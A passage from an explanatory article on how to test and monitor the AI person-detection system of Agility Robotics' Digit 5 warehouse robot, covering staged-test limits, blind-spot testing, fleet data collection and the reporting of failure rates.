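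Staged tests can't measure a rate that low, since 3,000 trials without a miss show only that the robot misses fewer than about one person in 1,000. They are better at finding particular blind spots. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend varying the sensor noise, partly hiding people and using conditions outside the training data, then checking whether the robot chooses a safe fallback and becomes less cautious once the situation is clear. Testers should include child-sized dummies, wheelchair users, people lying on the floor and people carrying large objects. Missing the same kind of person twice should count against the robot, even if its average over everyone else is good.

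Ideally, Agility would collect data from its fleet before anyone removes the barriers. Its robots already work at nine customer sites, where staff presumably walk past the plexiglass all day. The company could run Digit 5's detector there and check it against separate cameras to count the misses, without putting anyone in danger. It would then need to report how often the robot missed someone, how close people came before it stopped, how often it failed to sit down safely, and how often it stopped unnecessarily. Unnecessary stops matter because staff are more likely to tamper with a robot that keeps stopping.

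Agility Robotics accepts much of this in principle. It wants companies to measure how often safety-related AI fails, and to keep monitoring robots after delivery in case the AI gets worse or encounters something new. But it hasn't committed to publishing the results, which customers and regulators would need to judge the failure rate themselves.

Even three million hours without an incident in warehouses would be weak evidence of safety in a kitchen, where people are smaller, closer and less predictable. Agility expects to need better technology and more evidence before its robots can work among the public or in homes.
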